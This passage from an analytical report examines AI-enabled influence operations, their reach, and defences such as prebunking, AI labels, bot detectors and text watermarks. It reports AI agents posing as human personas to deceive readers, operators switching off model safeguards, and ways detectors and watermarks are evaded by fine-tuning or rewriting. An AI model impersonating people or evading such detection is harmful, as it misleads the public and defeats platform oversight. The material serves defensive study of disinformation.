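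Dana has never met the nurse and can reasonably doubt that she exists, but the activist's contacts already knew the person they thought was writing, so the usual advice to be wary of strangers would not have helped them. Knowing the apparent sender may be a stronger cue than any job title, but no experiment described so far has tested this, and Anthropic does not report whether any of the contacts changed their views.

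### Accounts that agents ran themselves

In most of these operations, people chose the message and used a language model for writing or office tasks. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times report, describes campaigns that left much more to AI agents. US officials and security researchers told the newspaper that groups in Iran, China and Israel had downloaded Chinese open-source models, usually switched off the safeguards, and set hundreds of agents to work. The agents opened fake accounts on platforms such as Facebook and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and current events, and coordinated what the accounts said. The sources called the campaigns crude.

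According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, agents run by IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, operated about 1,000 accounts that commented on Israeli politics before an election. Some accounts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. The company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, denied that it ran influence campaigns and called the work defensive research. He said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, that only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments had not boosted engagement much.

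One would expect posts on both sides from either a technical test or an attempt to inflame an argument, so the content does not settle the dispute. If Sellek's figures are right, nine in ten of the accounts were useless before any cue could affect anybody. Automation lets an operator send more messages with fewer staff, but that doesn't mean real people read them, or that those who do find them more convincing.

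### How far the operations spread

The Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020, classifies an operation by where its content travels. The table summarizes each category and lists the ratings that OpenAI and Anthropic assigned. Bogus Bylines has two ratings, one for its articles and one for its operators' social media comments.

| Category | What it takes | Operations |
|---|---|---|
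| 1 | Content stays in one community on one platform | Kenyan tweets |
| 2 | Several platforms, with little sign that real people picked the content up | 70 invented news sites; Malaysian election platform; impersonated Iranian activist; Bogus Bylines (comments) |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some spread to real audiences | International Burke Institute (low end); Iranian state-aligned users; Bangladeshi fake news; UAE-linked operation |
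| 4 | News media outside the operation carry the content | Central African radio; Bogus Bylines (articles) |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people respond to it or pass it on | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A change of policy or a call for violence follows | None |

Most of the operations that relied on fake accounts or invented websites reached few real people. Anthropic found that most of the content it identified, including the 8,913 articles, drew little or no authentic engagement. The Burke Institute's posts typically got few views. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found no meaningful spread to wider audiences in the Chinese cases either.

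Anthropic names established state media as the main exception, because radio and television stations already have audiences. That is very likely true, but the evidence is more about the outlets than about the material Claude helped write. The published examples Anthropic matched to Claude's output ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that went out on air. Anthropic could not tell how much of the Russian outlets' work had passed through Claude, and it did not rate these cases on the scale.

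Placing articles in independent media also seems to work better than running fake accounts. In Bogus Bylines, the same operators tried both, and their comments got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The scale exaggerates this pattern somewhat, because media coverage raises an operation's category however few people read it. An article with 50 readers on a small news site could put an operation in Category 4, while a fake account whose posts reached 100,000 real users of one platform would score lower. Antoniuk reports that one outlet that published the invented journalists had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that figure doesn't show how many opened the articles.

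OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category 5, the first operation to receive that rating, because a politician responded to the story about the Peruvian schools. But the operators mostly used ChatGPT for internal reports, so the rating is poor evidence that model-written messages can reach a large public.

A difference of one category may not mean much. Anthropic put the Malaysian platform in Category 2 because it saw no breakout into authentic communities. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3, although it found no evidence that the videos had reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. As OpenAI reads the scale, both would probably be in Category 2.

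Operators can also mislead investigators by creating false signs of success. In 2024, OpenAI gave the Russian operation Stop News a Category 3 rating, partly because it appeared to have media partners. In *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), the company judged that those partnerships were probably fictional. Follower counts can also mislead. In another case, OpenAI found an account with 17,000 followers that the operators had apparently taken over from someone else, so the followers had probably never chosen to read its propaganda.

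A more serious limitation is that some operations don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns meant to go viral but fits poorly with those that build relationships or join communities. The impersonated activist is an example of the latter. An operation that persuaded 20 well-connected dissidents in private might matter a great deal yet stay in a low category.

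A high rating doesn't show persuasion either. None of these reports measures what people believed before and after they saw the content, so they can't show whether an invented institute or a group of false outlets repeating the same message changed anyone's mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, also treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question, while accepting that AI can increase their quantity and quality.

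### The operations nobody has exposed

This section covers only operations that were exposed. If careful operations are harder to catch, exposed operations will be clumsier on average than operations as a whole. Suppose that, of 100 operations, 80 are clumsy and reach nobody, while 20 are careful and reach many people. If investigators catch half of the clumsy ones and a tenth of the careful ones, they will expose 40 clumsy operations and 2 careful ones. About 5% of the exposed operations would then have reached many people, compared with 20% of all operations.

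Published cases could also overrepresent successful campaigns, because campaigns that spread widely attract journalists and fact-checkers. The true success rate could therefore be higher or lower than the published cases suggest.

Early detection also makes an operation's reach harder to interpret. Anthropic often sees an operation while its operators are still planning and writing, and it banned several of the accounts before they could build an audience. Their low reach is partly due to the bans, so it is weak evidence of how the same messages would have done after another year.

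OpenAI and Anthropic can also observe only the use of their own models. Once content leaves Claude, Anthropic has to rely on public information and other companies' data. Neither company can monitor people who run downloaded models on private computers, as the groups in the New York Times investigation did. Leaked internal documents, described in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), revealed the work of GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seems to have used AI to build influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Operators who choose downloadable models may be more skilled, or may want cues that a commercial model would refuse to write.

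The companies also have an interest in how these cases look, because a report of many banned accounts with small audiences makes a company seem vigilant and its product not very dangerous. They choose which cases to publish, so outsiders cannot work out how common any cue is among all the operations the companies have found.

Outside evidence supports several of the cases. Journalists confirmed that the Burke Institute had listed people without their knowledge, Meta took down related activity on Facebook and Instagram, and an investigative group had independently identified people in the Central African network. It is therefore fairly safe to believe that operators are inventing institutions, journalists and independent confirmation. The estimates of reach depend much more on the companies' own judgement.

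## Defences that work on the reader

Companies can ban only the operations they find, so some AI-written messages will reach readers. Those readers can be trained or warned beforehand, shown a label with the message, or given a correction later. Some of these defences depend more than others on the reader noticing that something is wrong. An agent that writes well enough will fool Dana if she has to work out for herself that the nurse is a machine. Whether she notices matters much less if a chemist she trusts explains the safety data to her.

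The table ranks the defences from those that depend most on noticing a cue to those that depend least.

| Defence | What the reader has to notice | Tests on AI-written messages |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting AI text by eye | Signs of a machine author | Several |
| Prebunking about manipulation techniques | The technique, in a message nobody has pointed out | Apparently none |
| Accuracy prompts | That a particular claim may be wrong | Apparently none |
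| Warnings and training about AI persuasion | That an AI may be arguing one side | A few, with chatbots and a writing assistant |
| AI-authorship labels | The label | Several |
| Corrections | Nothing in the original message | Mostly of AI-written corrections, not AI-written falsehoods |

### Spotting AI text by eye

People already struggled to tell AI-written text from human writing several years ago. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman as evidence of this. That paper's title, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, suggests that the problem lies in the rules of thumb people use.

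In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), 1,095 people read two online discussions, each with five replies, and tried to select the replies written by bots. The bots ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Participants identified the writers correctly 42% of the time. If each reply counted as a separate judgement, random guessing would have averaged 50%.

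The test was harder than real life in one respect. The human authors were playing characters, which the researchers had described to them just as they described the bots' characters to the models. Real people writing as themselves might be easier to recognise. Participants also said they felt less comfortable reading the posts they took to be from bots, which Radivojevic and colleagues interpret as a sign that people can sense something wrong. But they were asked after making their selections, so believing that a bot wrote a post may have caused the discomfort.

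Other studies also suggest that people have trouble recognising AI. In small demonstrations, Doshi and colleagues had college students spend 20 minutes discussing an invented ballot measure with GPT-4 bots and members of the research team, and the students failed to identify the bots. Gallegos and colleagues gave some participants an AI-written policy message with no stated author. Only 31% thought an AI had written it, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. The models in all these studies are old, and newer ones are unlikely to be easier to spot.

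Correct grammar misleads people who are trying to identify AI texts. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, some participants received feedback on their guesses and others did not. Among those without feedback, people who believed that AI writes grammatically did better than people who didn't. The AI texts were largely free of errors, so mistakes were the wrong sign to look for. The result is tentative because few of the beliefs surveyed were related to success, and those that were differed between the two groups.

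People are much better at recognising AI when the setting reveals it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, even when nothing on the screen identified it as one. Dana sees a reply under her post from an account with a name and a profession, so she lacks the cue that a chat window would give her.

### Prebunking

Training in manipulation techniques teaches readers to recognise a trick, so they don't need to know whether a person or a machine is using it. This kind of prebunking warns readers that somebody may try to mislead them, shows them a harmless example of the trick, and explains what is wrong with it.

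Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five videos, each about 90 seconds long and covering one manipulation technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false choices between two options, scapegoating or personal attacks. In five experiments with 5,416 Americans, participants watched one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten invented social media posts, some of which used the technique being tested.

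The videos improved people's ability to recognise the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. For comparison, Roozenbeek and colleagues cite short written tips that improved people's ability to spot false headlines by 0.20. The videos had smaller effects on which posts people judged trustworthy (0.10 to 0.32) and which they said they would share (0.10 to 0.22), and some of these effects were not statistically significant.

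The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, some viewers saw a headline and had to say which manipulation technique it contained, as did a comparison group who had not seen the advertisement. There were 22,632 answers. The difference between the groups was h = 0.09, where

h = 2 arcsin √(share correct among viewers) − 2 arcsin √(share correct in the comparison group).

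If half the comparison group answered correctly, this amounts to about 4.5 more correct answers per hundred. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.10 was the smallest effect worth having, and this one was just below it. For the video on emotional language, the effect was only 0.05.

In all these tests, researchers asked people to judge posts, but people scrolling through a feed get no such prompt. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested the emotional-language video in a simulated feed and recorded what people liked, shared and lingered over. Across four experiments with 3,832 people, the video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when every manipulative post in the feed used emotional language (d = 0.16). It had no reliable effect on sharing when the feed also contained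 posts with other manipulation techniques, or when it consisted of real tweets.

The real tweets were a slightly unfair test of the video, because a tweet can be emotional without being manipulative, and viewers may have been right to share it. The poor result with the mixed feed is harder to explain this way, because the feed used the same kind of invented posts as the successful experiments of 2022. However, the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites another study in which prebunking did reduce engagement with misinformation in a simulated setting.

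The largest attempt to measure behaviour on a real platform was inconclusive. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) targeted 967,640 Twitter users with advertisements showing either the emotional-language video or an unrelated one. They found no meaningful difference in what the two groups posted. In the pilot study, 0.47% of the tweets with links in each group led to unreliable sites. But the researchers estimate that only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw a video. If the video had cut such links by 10% among its viewers, the fall across the whole group would have been about 0.75%, which is easy to miss. Different time windows also produced significant effects in opposite directions, which is a good reason to be suspicious of field results that depend on one window.

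The effects of prebunking also fade. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) followed people for about a month after three kinds of training. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Training | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one false claim on climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
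| A game about six manipulation techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 |

The rows are not directly comparable because their outcomes differ. According to the paper's discussion, the effects of videos were no longer significant within two weeks, which does not fit the 29-day result from its final video experiment. What people remembered of the training predicted how long its effect lasted. A second video that explained again how to spot the technique raised the 29-day effect to 0.44, while a video that only repeated the warning did little.

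### Calm text with citations

No published experiment seems to have tested technique-based prebunking against messages written by a language model. There is reason to expect it to work less well against them. The Zurich agents' comments on Reddit cited outside sources far more often than they replaced reasoning with emotion, so a reader trained to look for emotional language would find nothing wrong with many of them and might even take a calm tone as a good sign.

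None of the five videos covers false experts. Games can cover impersonation, and *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) found that a 15-minute game gave players some resistance to real viral posts that used manipulation techniques. Such training might lead Dana to doubt the nurse. It would be less useful against the toxicology study, because honest writers cite studies too, so she would also need to check whether the study exists and what it found.

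If she instead learned to distrust every citation, she would reject the council's safety report along with the nurse's study. Critics of prebunking worry about this kind of general distrust. According to the American Psychological Association's statement, some prebunking makes ambiguous but real news seem slightly less reliable, though a recent meta-analysis found that prebunking improves people's ability to tell true from false overall. The association adds that some of the apparent distrust may come from study design, such as showing people an unusually large number of false items.

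The best evidence for this worry comes from a study of other defences. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, tips for spotting false news and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Almost all of these lowered belief in false claims, but in the United States and Poland they also lowered belief in true ones.

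A defence that makes readers doubt true and false claims alike can do more harm than good, because most of what people read is true. Suppose a feed contains 95 true claims and 5 false ones, and the defence makes readers 5 percentage points less likely to believe each claim. On average, a reader would reject 4.75 more true claims and 0.25 more false ones, or 19 true claims for each false one.

### Accuracy prompts

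An accuracy prompt asks people to think about whether something is true, usually before they share it. The idea is that people often share things without considering their accuracy, but would care if reminded. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite a field experiment in which such prompts led Twitter users to share more from high-quality sources such as CNN and the New York Times. They also cite evidence that the effect depends on people's political allegiance. These results concern sharing, and someone can stop sharing a claim and still believe it.

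No experiment on accuracy prompts seems to have used AI-written messages. Such a prompt can help only if the reader would notice the problem after a moment's thought, which is plausible for an absurd headline but less so for a technical argument. When Dana asks herself whether the nurse's claim is accurate, she may consider the journal, the headaches and the timing, and conclude that it is.

Claims that are misleading but not false are even harder to defend against. Suppose the toxicology study is real, but found headaches only at a thousand times the concentration in the town's water. The sentence "a study linked this compound to headaches" would be accurate, and a reader who took the prompt seriously and looked up the study could end up more confident in the claim.

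### Warnings and training about AI persuasion

Recent experiments have instead tested warnings about the persuader. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side. All participants then talked to a model that tried to change their minds about a political issue. The two experiments had 3,208 participants and used GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.5.

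The warning cut attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The pooled reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations in the larger experiment seem to have had fairly small effects to begin with. Telling people which side the model would argue for added no detectable protection.

These experiments provide the most relevant evidence on calm, factual messages. In one of them, the researchers randomly told the model to use facts or emotional appeals. The warning's relative effect did not vary significantly between the two approaches or across 15 other political topics. This makes sense because the warning is about one-sidedness, and a polite message full of citations can be as one-sided as an angry one.

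Trust in AI in general did not fall significantly, so the warning doesn't seem to have worked by making people suspicious of everything an AI produces. But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether people also became more resistant to an AI that gave a fair account. They suggest that further research study this, along with factual beliefs, where there may not be good arguments on both sides.

More elaborate training can also work. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) had people act as a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose the replies that would earn a reward. The tutorial included examples of how models use credibility, emotion and personal details to persuade. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried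 to get money from them without naming a cause, or promoted particular hotels.

The tutorial reduced the chatbot's odds of success by 42%. If half the control group had given in, about 37% of the trained group would have. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 4% to 65%. The chatbot succeeded less often with trained participants in all three situations, including the request from a real charity, so some of the resistance may have been indiscriminate. Among people who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause, but these groups were small.

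In these experiments, the persuasion came soon after the warning or training, and it came through a chatbot. Readers targeted by an influence operation have neither advantage. Dana might have read a general warning about AI persuasion last month, but to apply it she would first have to suspect that the nurse was an AI, and people are bad at telling AI accounts from human ones. In a more realistic test, researchers would warn people about AI accounts that pose as human, wait a week or two, and then have such an account reply to them among ordinary posts.

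### Why labels can work and change nothing

A label would spare Dana the guesswork, but labels made no measurable difference to persuasion in the survey experiment on policy messages by Gallegos and colleagues that Hedrih described, even though 92% of those who saw one believed it. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the message's effect by 0.1 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0. Since the messages moved people by almost 10 points, the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of their effect. The label also did not reliably change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

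Older participants were an exception, responding less to messages with the AI label than to those with the human one. The wording may also have mattered. An "expert AI model" sounds more impressive than "AI-generated", so any distrust of machines could have cancelled out respect for expertise.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested the European Union's plainer label, "AI-generated", in conversations with a chatbot. Attitudes moved by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points. Nearly everyone remembered the label, but nearly everyone knew they were talking to a chatbot anyway, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a label revealed that an apparent person was a machine.

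An AI label can lower people's opinion of a message without weakening its effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 3,861 people. Readers thought a news article about a proposed policy was less accurate when it had an AI label, and they were less interested in the policy, but they were no less likely to support it. This difference between opinion and effect may explain why older research seemed more favourable to labels. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them, but that judgement doesn't show that the arguments influenced them less.

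Recognising that a machine wrote a message need not weaken its argument. If the message gives the concentration of a disinfectant and the safe limit, learning that a machine wrote it does not change whether those figures are correct. Readers should care who the author is only to the extent that they are taking the author's word.

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. People treat a photograph as evidence because they assume a camera recorded a real event, and the label removes that assumption.

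A personal story resembles the photograph more than the figures. The nurse's eleven years of experience and her daughter's headaches are evidence only if the nurse exists. An AI label should therefore weaken her reply more than it weakened the policy messages, from which Gallegos and colleagues had removed details about the author. Nobody seems to have tested this, although the Zurich agents often claimed first-hand experience.

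Labels can also do harm. The Debrief, a news site, reports on an experiment in which disclosing that AI had written a post made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

### Disclosing the purpose

Telling readers what a message is for seems to help them more than telling them what wrote it. A third group in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* saw the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. This group's attitudes moved by 6.3 points, about half as far as those of the other groups. Its members also reported arguing back more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were no angrier. Because they saw the purpose, the method and the concealment together, the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

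Other warnings have failed. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked about a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

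The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings reduced measures of trust and objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and reduced people's certainty that they were right by an estimated 0.08 or 0.09. The researchers had decided in advance to call a warning ineffective only if they could rule out a benefit of 0.15. They could not rule that out for certainty, because the confidence intervals extended to about 0.2, so a small benefit remains possible.

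A warning also failed in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which had 2,582 participants. People wrote about a social issue using software that suggested how to finish their sentences, and the suggestions always favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side even when they were told about the bias before or after writing.

One possible explanation is that a warning helps people who already want to resist. Orchinik and Rand mostly had their chatbots argue against participants' existing views, so a warning gave people a reason to object, which they were already inclined to do. Someone whose chatbot agrees with them has little to object to. People using the writing assistant were composing the argument themselves, so it was hard for them to see it as an outside attempt to persuade them. If this is right, warnings will do least for the readers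 that many influence operations reach, such as the strong Republicans who saw most of the Russian posts in 2016.

Operators will not reveal their instructions voluntarily, so labels and disclosures protect readers from hidden campaigns only if a platform can detect the accounts or a law can force the people behind them to disclose.

### Corrections by people and by AI

A correction can work on readers who noticed nothing wrong when they first read the claim. The fact-checks that Hoes and colleagues tested reduced false beliefs, but the effects of all the defences had disappeared a week later in the United States, the only country where they checked whether the effects lasted. Roozenbeek and colleagues point out that corrections rarely reach everyone who saw the original claim, and that a false claim can keep influencing people even after they accept that it is false.

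Fact-checkers mostly judge whether a claim is true, so they can miss messages that are accurate but selective. Hoes and colleagues tried giving readers tips on recognising slanted news instead of false news, hoping they would learn to look for missing context without becoming more sceptical of everything. In almost all cases the revised defences did no better than the usual versions, and both made people doubt true claims. Those results concern claims that were simply true or false, so they don't show whether the tips helped with misleading ones. The researchers also measured how well people identified biased news, but reported this separately from their main results.

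The evidence is stronger for having a language model write a correction for one person and answer their objections. In the experiments described earlier, AI systems that could use facts reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and a bot with access to news articles moved people towards the right answer on political claims. This approach doesn't rely on the person noticing a manipulation technique. The AI system can also correct a misleading use of a true fact by supplying what is missing. In Dana's case, it could explain that the study used a far higher dose.

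The evidence is less clear on whether an AI that corrects misinformation should disclose that it is an AI. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. It also describes an experiment with 554 people in which talking to a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and did so more when people thought they were talking to a human. Other research on conspiracy beliefs, however, found about the same effect whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI. In any case, an AI that pretended to be human would be copying the deception that its correction is supposed to undo.

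The same method can also spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned to a model that argued for or against it. The models could persuade people that the theories were true. An AI system's skill at correcting beliefs is therefore no protection in itself, because whoever writes its instructions decides whether it corrects false beliefs or promotes them.

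The model then had a second conversation with the participants it had deceived and corrected every false claim it had made. This was possible because the researchers knew which false claims each participant had heard. After a real operation, somebody would first have to discover that the nurse was invented, find the people who had received her messages, and persuade them to have a second conversation about tap water that lasts several minutes.

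## Defences that work on accounts, text and networks

Someone has to discover that the nurse is invented before anyone can tell Dana. Platforms and researchers look for signs of deception in an account's history, text and connections to other accounts. AI companies can also monitor how customers use their models. Newly composed text removes some of these signs but barely affects others.

### Scoring one account at a time

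Bot detectors such as BotHunter, the program from the COVID-19 study, score accounts one at a time. Older detectors relied on habits typical of scripted bots, such as posting very often, at regular times and with many hashtags.

A language model can improve an account's posts but can't change the date the account was opened. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested how well such records identify bots, using 2,432 hand-labelled Twitter accounts, 43% of which were bots. One classifier used only an account's history and profile, including its age, follower count and the digits in its name. Another used only the text of the account's biography and one post.

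Katyal measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. The history classifier reached 0.977, the text classifier reached 0.830, and a classifier using both reached 0.981.

Katyal then changed the bots' posts so that they had about as many links, hashtags and mentions as human posts. The text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the history classifier's had to stay the same because its inputs didn't include the posts. The test shows that text features are fragile, but Katyal only simulated the rewriting on older accounts, so the test doesn't show that account history would expose real language-model agents.

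The choice of human accounts probably also raised the 0.977 a lot. Of the humans, 46% had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the humans had about 9,800 followers and the bots about 175. Well-known people are fairly easy to tell from obscure accounts, but Dana, who has no badge and perhaps 200 followers, might look more like the bots. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) makes a similar criticism of bot detection tests in general and recommends including real people who post as often as bots do but don't coordinate with anyone.

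Researchers who study model-driven accounts are less optimistic about the older detectors. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports that these detectors perform notably worse on such accounts, and proposes analysing text and behaviour together. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) argue that better text analysis may provide the stronger clues, which is nearly the opposite of Katyal's advice.

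They may disagree because they have different operators in mind. An operator who opens a thousand new accounts will have trouble hiding how new they are. Katyal accepts that account age won't expose operators who build up accounts over years or take over other people's. With a stolen account, a sudden change in behaviour is a better clue than the account's overall record.

### How many flags are right

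Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because bots are usually a small minority. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are bots. A detector catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,000 accounts. The share of its flags that are right is

bots caught ÷ (bots caught + other accounts flagged) = 900 ÷ (900 + 1,980) ≈ 31%.

If the bots switch to composed text and the catch rate falls to 50%, the share becomes

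500 ÷ (500 + 1,980) ≈ 20%.

The detector still accuses 1,980 innocent users, and it now misses 500 bots instead of 100.

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. Katyal's history classifier found 89% of the bots in its sample, and 93% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Given the sample's mix of accounts, it must have wrongly flagged about 5% of the humans. With the same error rates on a platform where 1% of accounts are bots, only about 15% of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

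A platform can therefore do better by treating a flag as a reason to investigate further. Suppose that, in the example with composed text, a second check tests whether flagged accounts share a login device. It confirms 80% of the flagged bots and 1% of the other flagged accounts. That leaves 400 bots and about 20 innocent users, so 95% of the confirmed flags are right. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a family of keen posters who share one computer might fail both.

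### Text that nobody has posted before

Near-duplicate matching looks for posts that share most of their wording. A simple version divides the number of words that two posts have in common by the number of different words in the pair. Take two posts from the scripted bot's template:

- The new disinfectant is giving people in Northgate migraines
- The new disinfectant is giving people in Southfield migraines

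The two posts share eight of their ten different words, a similarity of 80%. If a language model instead writes "Ever since they changed the water, my head has been killing me", that sentence shares only "the" with the first post, so the similarity is one word in 20, or 5%.

Software that compares meanings could still connect these posts. This may help, because the model-run accounts on Chirper repeated themselves in meaning more than humans did. But the software would also connect the posts to those of real residents who have complained about headaches. People who share a worry often say much the same thing, so similar meaning is much weaker evidence of a common author than similar wording.

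AI-text classifiers are meant to detect machine-written messages even when each message is unique. To train one, Trokhymovych and colleagues had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users. They gave the models a description of each user, and sometimes the user's earlier messages, and had them write a reply at the point where the user had replied. This produced 263,594 pairs of human and AI messages in 17 languages.

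The table gives the AUC for judging a single message. The last column uses posts from the fox8 botnet, a group of Twitter accounts that seemed to run on ChatGPT in 2023.

| Detector | Imitated Reddit and Telegram users | Fox8 botnet |
|---|---|---|
| Existing detectors | 0.60–0.70 | 0.54–0.62 |
| Best type of classifier trained on the new data | 0.96–0.97 | 0.71–0.72 |

The new classifiers are clearly better than the existing ones on the botnet, but an AUC of 0.72 means that a randomly chosen human post looks more machine-like than a randomly chosen bot post 28% of the time. Because people far outnumber bots, a platform couldn't act on these scores alone. Researchers found the fox8 accounts because some of their posts revealed that an AI had written them, so the sample leaves out more careful operators.

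Trokhymovych and colleagues also average the scores of all an account's posts. Some of the errors on single posts cancel out, so this should help with an account that posts a lot, but it can't help with one that has written only to Dana.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested what happens when an operator trains a model further on ordinary tweets. They generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics. Under ideal conditions, a classifier recognised posts from the standard models with up to 99% accuracy, because the posts were long and had too many emojis. Accuracy dropped sharply for models with the extra training, especially when the detector had no access to the model that wrote the posts, as is usual with a hidden operation. Human readers did no better, correctly identifying the writer of such posts 54% of the time.

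Dawkins and colleagues only wanted the posts to sound like Twitter and weren't trying to evade detection. Any operator who wants natural-sounding posts may therefore make them harder to detect without meaning to.

Even a perfect AI-text classifier wouldn't identify influence operations. If a resident who isn't confident in written English asked a chatbot to tidy up an honest complaint about the water, the classifier would flag the complaint. It would pass a lie that a water-filter seller had typed by hand, and this would be the correct result because a person wrote the text.

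### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI company adds to its model's text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method that future Claude models will use, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model often has several equally good options for the next word, such as "worried" and "concerned", and normally picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

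Length matters a great deal. In a simplified version, each choice is between two equally good words, and text without the watermark matches the key half the time. The chance that all n choices match by accident is

(1/2)^n.

With 10 choices, the chance of a false match is about 1 in 1,000, so a platform that checked a million human posts would get nearly 1,000 false matches. With 30 choices, the chance is about 1 in a billion. Real detectors don't need every choice to match, but they also become more reliable as the text gets longer.

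Companies can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* to help show that they comply with EU law. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), signatories need not watermark text of under 200 tokens, the word fragments that models work with. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, equates this to roughly 150 words. Most social media posts are shorter, but more than half of the Zurich agents' Reddit comments would have been too long for this exemption.

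Anthropic adds that the watermark is sparser in factual passages, where fewer words can be swapped without making the text wrong. This is unfortunate because messages full of factual claims were among the most persuasive in the experiments on AI persuasion. A complete rewrite removes the watermark, while lighter editing leaves some of it. The remaining watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved, which could mean that Claude heavily edited text a person wrote.

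Each company's key detects only text from its own models, so someone checking the nurse's reply might have to try several detectors. Under the code, companies have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Freshfields reports that researchers, journalists and fact-checkers will get free access without limits on volume.

Watermark coverage also varies by company. Anthropic is introducing its watermark worldwide, but *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) describes a plan for text generated in the EU. Posts generated outside the EU for European readers might therefore carry no OpenAI watermark. Operators who run a downloaded model on their own computers control how it picks words, so they don't have to keep a watermark.

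### Evidence of common control

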